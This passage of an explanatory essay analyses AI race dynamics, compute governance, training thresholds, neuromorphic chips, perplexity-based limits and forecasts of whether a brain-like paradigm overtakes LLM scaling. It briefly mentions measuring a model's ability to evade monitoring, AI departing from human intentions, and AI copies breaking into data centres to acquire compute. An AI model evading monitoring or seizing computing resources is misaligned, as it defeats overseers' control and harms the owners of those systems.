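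The most dangerous time might come just after rivals discover the leader. In the model, this news changes only what teams know. In AI, it also helps rivals catch up, as DeepSeek did within four months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Suppose the hidden leader's capability is 0.9 and its nearest rival's is 0.1. If the news left both capabilities unchanged, the risk would be 20%. If it helped the rival reach 0.7, the lead would shrink from 0.8 to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 80%.

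### How much luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues criticise the earlier model for assuming that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their own model of two competing states the better performer only has a better chance:

A's chance of winning = exp(m × A's score) ÷ [exp(m × A's score) + exp(m × B's score)]

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and almost 100% when m is 100. If two states with full enmity know they are equally capable, the formula implies an equilibrium caution of 2 ÷ m, up to a maximum of 1. They take full precautions when m is 2, but their caution falls to 0.2 when m is 10, because cutting corners then improves their chances of winning much more.

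Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead is very likely to win it. They expect races to be less decisive when researchers have to search through many ideas, and more decisive when a technology improves on an existing one. Finding a brain-like method requires that kind of broad search, so governments have little reason to fear openness about who is looking for one. Once a method works and others know how to build it, the race would become more decisive and openness about small leads more dangerous. If Byrnes is right about the speed of takeoff, governments might have only months to notice the change.

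Losing teams can cause disasters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the loser affects safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state alone bears the burden of its own caution while both benefit from it. This matters if the method is cheap, since a group that came second could still easily finish training its own system.

A large lead is not always safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower waits until it has caught up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. An LLM company that suddenly fell behind would be a very capable follower, so the risk would depend heavily on how hostile it was to the new leader.

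Nobody has measured µ, e or m for AI, so the percentages are useful only for comparing one case with another. Both the 2013 and 2023 models assume that caution always slows teams down, although an AI that reliably follows instructions is both safer and a better product. They also treat capability as fixed and have teams make one choice instead of responding to each other for years. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an agreement could keep teams' caution above the equilibrium level, but secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

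### Why governments regulate chips

An agreement or a law needs something that outsiders can check. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is better suited to this than data or algorithms. Governments can deny people access to physical chips, whereas an algorithm can be copied at almost no cost. Large clusters are also easy to detect, operations are easy to count, and a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips.

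Their suggestions include an international register of AI chips, reports from cloud companies about large customers, and hardware that several parties must approve before a risky training run can start. To protect privacy, they would exempt small-scale computing. They also define AI chips as high-end data centre chips, which excludes gaming cards. These limits are sensible for LLMs, but the rules would not cover the kind of system Byrnes expects, which could be trained on one gaming card.

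### Export controls

Whether American export controls could stop China from training a brain-like system depends almost entirely on how much compute the training takes. At 10²⁴ FLOP, even very strict controls would leave China enough chips, since Wuhan's computing centre alone could train the system in about a month. At 10²⁸ FLOP, the controls would matter a great deal, because Colossus 2 in the US would need a little over six months, while Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, would need more than seven years.

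Neuromorphic chips could also weaken export controls because a country might make good ones with older equipment. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) warn in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that export rules based on operations per second could miss neuromorphic chips altogether. The United States could rewrite its rules to cover these chips by name, but that would not stop China from designing and making its own.

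### Training thresholds

Some rules apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A proposed international agreement to prevent superintelligence would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

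| Estimate for a brain-like system | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁴? | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byrnes's single gaming card | 2.5 × 10²¹ | No | No | No |
| A human lifetime, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10²⁴ | At the limit | No | No |
| The same, with a first version as inefficient as AlexNet | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Greenblatt's inefficient first version | 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

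Thresholds would therefore most likely cover the first, inefficient version of a brain-like system and miss the efficient later ones. A regulator who learned from that first case would have a short time to write a better rule. The European Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model that uses less compute if it judges the model equally capable, but somebody has to bring the model to its attention.

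LLMs are already falling below the higher threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the training compute estimated for Grok 4. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve, even without a new paradigm.

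A cap on training runs might stay effective longer than a reporting threshold. The proposed agreement would also restrict research on algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. But Forethought argues that if most algorithmic improvements work best at large scale, as the transformer's record suggests, a cap would also deprive developers of much of their benefit. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who kept increasing their compute, but every 13 months for one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A thousandfold gain would take a little over six years at the agreement's assumed rate and nearly 11 at the slower rate, and most of the gain at the slower rate came from the transformer alone. If progress under a cap were that slow, the cap would last longer and governments would have less reason to restrict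 research.

Some proposals would let training runs keep growing while slowing the discovery of better algorithms. Forethought doubts this would work, because methods that depend on scale for their advantage become easier to notice as compute grows. For example, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

A compute cap may not be able to hold back a brain-like method. If the method needs only 10²⁴ FLOP, developers can find it, test it and use it without breaking the cap. The cap would also encourage them to look for it, since they could no longer improve their models by training larger ones. Forethought's reasoning applies only if the method, like the transformer, needs far more compute to show its value.

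Neuromorphic chips would also make training compute harder to define. Work on spiking chips is measured in events, or spikes, instead of ordinary arithmetic operations. A regulator could convert spikes to FLOP, but Carlsmith's estimates range from 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, so the same training run could count as 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Continual learning is another problem, because training never ends. One copy working at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second uses about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. If 300 copies pooled what they learned, a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would pass the European threshold after about a year in use.

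### Watching data centres

The largest data centres are hard to hide, but a training run on a thousand H100s draws only about a megawatt, which a medium-sized data centre can supply without anyone noticing. The world's AI chips in January 2026 could have handled about 15,000 training runs of that size at once. Cloud companies could report every customer who rents 1,000 chips for a month, but most of those customers would be doing ordinary work.

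A neuromorphic machine as small as Intel's Hala Point would be even harder to spot from outside. The factories making the chips would be easier to watch, at least at first. Kashif and colleagues describe a young supply chain with small production runs and specialised processes, so a government could probably learn who was buying the chips. That would become harder if many older factories began making them.

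Kembery expects small or hidden AI models to defeat rules based on compute, and wants governments to focus more on access to algorithms and the security of research ideas. Governments could, for example, ask a laboratory to delay a paper on a brain-like method. But officials might not recognise which paper mattered, and secrecy would keep the method from researchers who might find its dangers.

### Inspecting a system that keeps learning

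Kashif and colleagues also worry about inspection. Regulators usually assume that a developer can save a model's weights, test them and list the training data. A chip that keeps learning changes its weights during use, so a system that passed a test in January may behave differently in June. Its training data would also include any inputs it had received since the test.

They propose two replacement measures. The first is the energy needed to produce one answer on a standard test. Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 for a graphics chip. But this measures efficiency, and an efficient digit reader is not dangerous. The second is more useful:

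weight-change ratio = connections changed during a period ÷ all connections

A low, steady ratio means the system has barely changed since its last test. A sudden rise could prompt a new test or an automatic slowdown. But the ratio doesn't show what the system has learned, and an inspector would have to trust the chip's own record.

The paper's main example is weaker than its general argument. It uses NorthPole's efficiency to show how neuromorphic chips can escape compute thresholds, but NorthPole only ran a conventionally trained language model, and a training threshold would still apply to that model. The problem will become real if someone trains a powerful system on neuromorphic chips, which nobody has done.

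### OpenAI's yardstick

American AI companies have recently tried to agree on limits themselves. In September they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

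In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that much of an AI model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so developers should compare models by perplexity, where lower scores mean better prediction. Under this proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a measure. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good LLM with a tenth of the compute, the new model falls below a compute threshold but has the same perplexity. Recent data also suggest that perplexity can reveal a change of pace. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from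 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own codebase, so other companies cannot yet compare their models directly.

However, the measure did not capture the last major change in method. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, especially for reasoning.

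Anthropic's chief science officer made the same objection in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's results and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the scores Kaplan used for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Text prediction | Capability score |
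| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Starting point | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |

A limit on text prediction would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan adds that a company could easily make a model's perplexity, a measure of text prediction, look worse without weakening the model. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions.

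### A system not trained on text

A limit based on perplexity would allow a brain-like system of almost any ability if the system learned by seeing, moving and talking, as a child does. Such a system would never have practised assigning probabilities to the next token, so it might have no perplexity to report. Its developers could force it to try, but the score would be a poor measure of its ability. A brilliant physicist would probably predict OpenAI's code worse than GPT-3.5 does, yet could do research that GPT-3.5 could not.

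A limit might also make such a system arrive sooner. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Kaplan's concern that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better ways to train models. Pachocki expects AI to help produce a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027. Companies with thousands of AI agents would be able to explore alternatives to LLMs, and a cap on their usual way of improving LLMs would give them a reason to.

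Kaplan's own proposal would work better under a new paradigm because its measures don't depend on how a system learned. He wants companies to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, 凤凰网科技 reports. If a system kept learning in use, companies would have to repeat the tests as it improved.

Any voluntary scheme covers only the companies that join it. A small group with a secret method would publish no scores, and it might get ahead while the companies that had joined the agreement waited. Those companies would then have a strong reason to abandon it.

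Publishing scores also lets rivals see where they stand. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures help its competitors, and Anthropic revealed in its reply an unreleased November model well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. In the race models, this kind of information can encourage close rivals to take more risks. But companies can't agree on a limit without a way to check it, so the added risk may be worth accepting if an agreement follows.

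### Running many copies

Rules based on chips would keep some of their force even if training took little compute because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, large-scale deployment often needs thousands of specialised chips. At about 2.5 H100s per copy, a million copies of a brain-like system would need 2.5 million H100s and about 2.5 gigawatts of power. Governments would notice a site that large, and export controls could greatly reduce the number of copies a rival could run.

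This is a strong argument if the race is mainly about economic output or military production. A country with 100,000 H100s could run 40,000 artificial engineers, a fifteenth as many as the owner of Colossus 2. If each engineer also needed 100 terabytes of memory, the same chips could run only 80. Chip controls could then give governments years to adapt after the method became public.

The argument is much weaker if a few copies can do serious harm. Forty copies of an expert hacker would need only 100 H100s, and they might break into other people's data centres to get more. More efficient hardware would weaken it too. If a system ran on 50 watts, the upper end of Flourish's target, a million copies would draw only 50 megawatts, and their owners could spread them over hundreds of ordinary buildings.

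## How the possibility of a new paradigm should change forecasts

Companies and governments cannot prepare equally for every kind of AI, so they need some idea of which kind will come first. Many forecasts extrapolate from the progress of LLMs. A forecaster who thinks a new paradigm might reach AGI first can instead make separate forecasts for LLMs and for the new paradigm, then combine them.

### Combining two routes to AGI

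The combined forecast is a weighted average:

chance of an outcome = (chance that scaling is first × chance of the outcome in that case) + (chance that a new paradigm is first × chance of the outcome in that case)

Suppose a new paradigm has a 20% chance of reaching AGI before scaling does and, if it gets there first, a 40% chance of putting a new company in the lead. The chance that both happen is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. These numbers, like the others in this table, are illustrative.

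| Outcome | If scaling is first (80%) | If a new paradigm is first (20%) | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI by the end of 2030 | 70% | 25% | 61% |
| AGI by the end of 2035 | 95% | 55% | 87% |
| A new company leads | 30% | 40% | 32% |
| A new country leads | 5% | 15% | 7% |

In this example, the possibility of a new paradigm lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 only from 70% to 61%. It has a much larger effect on later dates. AGI has a 13% chance of arriving after 2035, and nine of those 13 percentage points come from the new paradigm. If 2035 passed without AGI, the forecaster should therefore raise the chance that a new paradigm will reach AGI first from 20% to about 70%.

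The new paradigm accounts for only eight of the 32 percentage points in the forecast for a new leading company. Ordinary competition accounts for the rest, which is realistic, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all taken the lead from one another since 2023. The new paradigm accounts for three of the seven points for a new leading country. No country has overtaken the United States in LLMs, so a forecaster who expects China to lead has more reason to care about alternatives to LLMs.

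The 8% depends heavily on both guesses. It falls to 1% if the new paradigm has a 5% chance of being first and a 20% chance of bringing a new leader, and rises to 30% if the chances are 50% and 60%.

### What a stall would do

The two guesses also depend on each other. While LLMs keep improving, companies have little reason to pursue other methods. If scaling stalled, researchers and money would move to those methods, which would also have more time to reach AGI first.

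A stall would also affect who leads, but the direction is harder to predict. The leading companies might assign thousands of researchers and AI agents to the search for a new method and find it themselves. Or followers might catch up during the pause, leaving everyone nearly level when the new method appeared. The next table compares these two views, both starting from the same 20%, 40% and 8%.

| | Scaling keeps working (75%) | Scaling stalls (25%) | Overall |
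| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new paradigm is first | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| It then brings a new leader, if a stall helps leaders | 60% | 28% | 40% |
| Both happen | 6% | 14% | 8% |
| It then brings a new leader, if a stall helps followers | 20% | 52% | 40% |
| Both happen | 2% | 26% | 8% |

If they learn of a stall, one forecaster should raise the 8% to 14% and the other should raise it to 26%. Someone who changed only the first guess would get 50% × 40%, or 20%, and both forecasters would disagree with that figure. Forecasters would therefore benefit from deciding in advance what a stall would mean for the leaders.

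### How one number spoiled a good forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "bio anchors" forecast had many inputs, but an error in one of them made its date wrong by many years. Cotra first estimated how much training compute AGI would need, using comparisons with biology such as a human lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution. She then estimated how fast developers' effective compute would grow as they spent more, chips became cheaper and algorithms improved. AGI would become affordable when effective compute reached the amount needed, which her central estimate put in the 2050s.

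Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that much of the forecast had held up. Scaling kept working, as Cotra expected, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But she assumed algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

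A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in 2020 as about twelve powers of ten, so

years to AGI = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Yearly growth | Years needed | Date of AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6-fold, as forecast | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold, correcting only algorithmic progress | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold, correcting everything | 12 | 2032 |

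Correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten years of error. Forecasts from more detailed models shifted by a similar amount. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which accounted for AI helping with research, gave 2043. John Crox reran it with newer data in 2025 and got 2030.

By comparison, a 100-fold error in the compute AGI needs would have moved the original date by less than four years. But two of Cotra's biological estimates, 10²⁸ FLOP based on a human lifetime and 10⁴¹ based on evolution, are 23 years apart at the rate of growth she expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating this requirement was the hard part, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised the model, replaced the biological estimates with his own. Alexander isn't sure whether Cotra's average was about right because the method worked or because she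 was lucky.

Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least. She relied mainly on one paper, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. Researchers later found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, so she should have assumed faster progress for AGI, not slower. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn also pointed out that she had used single values where she should have used ranges. Partly for that reason, her model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's typical forecast.

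A forecast of when brain-like AI will arrive probably depends most on when someone discovers the method. If the method needs only about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, the leading companies already have enough chips, and growth in compute hardly affects the arrival date. Forecasters have no trend they can use to predict when the discovery will happen.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's bio anchors forecast partly because a new paradigm could make its calculations irrelevant. He expected AGI before the 2050s, through either deep learning or another approach, because researchers would look for something better if deep learning was going to take that long. So far deep learning has progressed faster than Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky's reasoning is sound, because a second approach can only bring the date forward. If scaling had a 60% chance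 of reaching AGI by 2030 and an independent search for a new paradigm had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%.

People who say that AGI needs a new paradigm usually mean to suggest that it is further away. That follows if they have lowered their estimate of what scaling can do. If they have only added another possible way to reach AGI, they should expect it sooner.

### How long until the next paradigm?

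Alexander argues that AGI could be close even if LLMs can't reach it. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which he published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally important advance. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years for an advance of that size.

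The rule can also be written as a formula:

chance of a new paradigm within t years = t ÷ (age of the current one + t)

| Within | An advance as big as the transformer | An advance as big as deep learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 25 years | 74% | 61% |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end should assign a 25% chance to the necessary paradigm arriving within three to five years. He thinks the wait is probably shorter than the rule implies, because there are many more AI researchers than before, and AI will increasingly help them. He also expects little delay between discovery and use. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres needed for that now exist.

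The rule is meant for situations where we know little, and it uses no information about how brain research is going. In 2009, it would have given only a 2% chance of a new paradigm the following year, even though deep learning arrived in 2010. The estimate would have been so low because the previous landmark on Alexander's list was the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967. The percentages are also for an advance of a certain size, which may not be the one that leads to AGI. If AGI needs two more such advances, it will take longer.

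Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050, but adds that nobody knows. He thinks 2030 is possible because LLMs went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though developers had to build data centres and train many experts. Developers of the next paradigm would already have both. Byrnes doubts it will take less than five years because researchers are so far from understanding the brain's method, and he can't rule out more than 25.

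Byrnes's range is narrower than Lindy's law implies. For an advance as big as deep learning, the rule implies only a 37% chance of arrival in five to 25 years, with a 24% chance that it comes sooner and a 39% chance that it comes later. Byrnes's range draws on much more knowledge of the subject than a rule of thumb does, but it also depends on his theory that the brain's method is fairly simple. A forecaster who is less sure of that theory should give more weight to dates after 2050.

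Alexander and Byrnes disagree more sharply about who would lead. Alexander thinks the big laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving. If progress stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying existing ideas, then resume scaling where they left off. The same companies would probably stay in front. Byrnes expects a small group to get there first, which would make a new leader much more likely.

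AlexNet is evidence against part of Alexander's account. Three people in Toronto overtook hand-designed image recognition while it was still improving, so a new method can succeed before the old one fails. But Google bought their company within months. Given both facts, a forecaster would expect outsiders to have a fair chance of discovering a new paradigm and a smaller chance of keeping the lead.

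### What researchers thought in early 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published the best-known survey on whether scaling is enough in March 2025, with the report of its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the survey had 475 respondents, 67% from universities and 19% from companies.

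The panel's 24 researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so they saw only the first reasoning models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses they found in AI systems, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no humanlike memory of past events. LLMs have since become much better at long tasks, but the complaint about continual learning still applies.

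Another survey from about the same time gives a reason to discount the 76%. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, in November 2026. Researchers who misjudged mathematics by about 28 years may have misjudged scaling too. Still, mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, and other kinds of work may be harder for AI.

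The AAAI question also did not cover timing. A respondent who thought scaling would fail could still have expected another method to produce AGI by 2030, so the 76% is stronger evidence of respondents' views on scaling than of when they expected AGI.

### The forecasts of late 2026

Most professional AI forecasters now expect scaling to succeed very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, all predict that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

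Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly between 1.3 and 3 times as fast). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. In August, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4%.

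They then used several methods to forecast when AI would surpass the best AI researchers, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One method extrapolates the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and another extrapolates the speed-up that staff report. Every method assumes that the recent progress of LLMs will continue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If that progress stalled, all the forecasts would be wrong.

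The group has often revised its forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident". The large revision came less than three months later. Forecasters should be willing to revise, but changing a single input can move these forecasts by years, as it can with bio anchors.

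Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also produce exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). In November he raised his provisional estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%, according to Digg. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI with the full range of human abilities in two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

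| Forecast | What it is about | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that surpasses the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
| Byrnes | The next paradigm | Probably 2030 to 2050 |
| Lindy's law | An advance as big as the transformer | Median 2035 |
| Lindy's law | An advance as big as deep learning | Median 2042 |

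Legg and Hassabis work for a company that sells LLMs, so they have an incentive to be optimistic. Byrnes believes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, so his dates apply only if the first three forecasts fail. A forecaster who thinks either side could be right needs to give some weight to both.

### Who has been right lately

Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader would have done well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

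| What people were forecasting | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

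Not every forecast was too low. Todd's forecast that the leading companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 now looks too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic growth.

In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the old rate, so he often forecast a number halfway between. This was a mistake, because the faster rate lasted. Even careful forecasters were slow to accept that reasoning models had changed the trend, and those models were a much smaller change than a new paradigm would be. Forecasters will probably make the same mistake if a brain-like method starts to work.

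This record is a good reason for forecasters to take predictions of rapid LLM progress seriously. It is much less useful for estimating the chance of a new paradigm, because none arrived during those 18 months, which is a short time.

### Would better LLMs delay a new paradigm or hasten it?

As LLMs improve, an alternative has to beat a higher standard in less time. Under Lindy's law, an advance as big as deep learning would have an 11% chance of arriving before AGI if scaling got there in two years, and a 24% chance if scaling took five. Both figures are probably too high for a brain-like method, because the next big advance might be something else and developers would need time to turn it into AGI. The 20% in the first example is therefore reasonable for someone who expects LLMs to need five years or more, but high for someone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues.

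But better LLMs can also help researchers look for alternatives. If AI sped up the search for a new paradigm 1.7-fold, as much as it has sped up Anthropic's progress, the median wait for an advance as big as the transformer would fall from nine years to about five. That is a big assumption, because the 1.7 figure is for work on LLMs, where researchers already know what to improve. Companies will also mostly use their AI agents on LLMs as long as that is profitable.

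Success with LLMs makes it less likely that a new paradigm will reach AGI first, but more likely that one will appear soon afterwards. If AIs surpass the best human researchers in 2027 or 2028, they could well discover the brain's method within a few years, even if Byrnes is right that people would have needed until 2050.

In that case, the company that owned the AI researchers would probably make the discovery, so the shift would strengthen the existing leader. Byrnes doubts that LLMs will ever discover a new paradigm, though he says that if they did, his main concern would still be how dangerous the world becomes after the shift. But a forecast of who leads depends heavily on whether a university group or ten thousand of Anthropic's agents make the discovery.

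A failure of LLMs would have the opposite effects. AGI would come later and would be more likely to come from a new paradigm. The search for that paradigm would depend more on human researchers, who work in many places and can change employers.

### Signs that should change a forecast

A forecaster can decide now which events would change the estimates. The table's second column covers the 20% in the first example, and the third covers the 40%.

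| Sign | Chance that a new paradigm is first | Chance that it then brings a new leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An LLM system founds and runs a large company without human help | Much lower | Little change |
| The best models barely improve for a year despite much more compute | Higher | Depends on whether followers catch up |
| Governments or companies limit LLM training for years | Higher | Higher, if others can keep searching |
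| A brain-inspired method beats a well-tuned transformer with the same compute, at several scales | Much higher | Lower if its advantage grows with compute |
| A system that is not an LLM learns at work for months without forgetting | Higher | Higher if a newcomer built it |
| An LLM does the same | Lower | Little change |
| A leading AI company buys a brain-inspired laboratory | Slightly higher | Lower |
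| A promising group stops publishing | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Someone trains a competitive model on neuromorphic chips made with older equipment | Slightly higher | Higher, especially for China |

The first sign would be an LLM starting a company and building it to $1 billion a year in revenue by itself. Byrnes says AGI does not exist yet because no AI can do this, and he predicts that LLMs never will. If one did, he would lose his main reason for expecting a new paradigm to be necessary.

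Some signs of a new paradigm deserve much more weight than others. A forecaster who starts at 20%, or odds of one to four, can multiply those odds by how many times more likely a sign is if a new paradigm is coming than if it isn't. Start-ups often announce high scores for brain-inspired systems that lead nowhere, so such an announcement might be only 1.2 times as likely if a breakthrough is near, which would raise the forecast to 23%. A good result in a careful comparison with transformers at several scales might be ten times as likely, which would raise it to 71%. Waiting for such tests is usually wise, as it was with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

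If Byrnes is right, there may be few signs that a new paradigm is close to producing superintelligence. He expects that shortly before superintelligence, the crucial method will look much as probabilistic programming does today. Probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that handle uncertainty, has enthusiastic supporters, a few good benchmark results and some specialised commercial uses, but most people in AI ignore it. Greenblatt expects weaker versions of the new method to appear first, probably combined with LLMs, and this would give rivals and governments more warning.

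Seeing no early signs of a new paradigm is more reassuring if new paradigms usually give early warning. Suppose a forecaster gives a new paradigm a 10% chance of arriving within two years, then looks for early signs and finds none. If nine in ten such arrivals would have given some warning by then, the chance falls to about 1%. If only half would have, it falls to about 5%.
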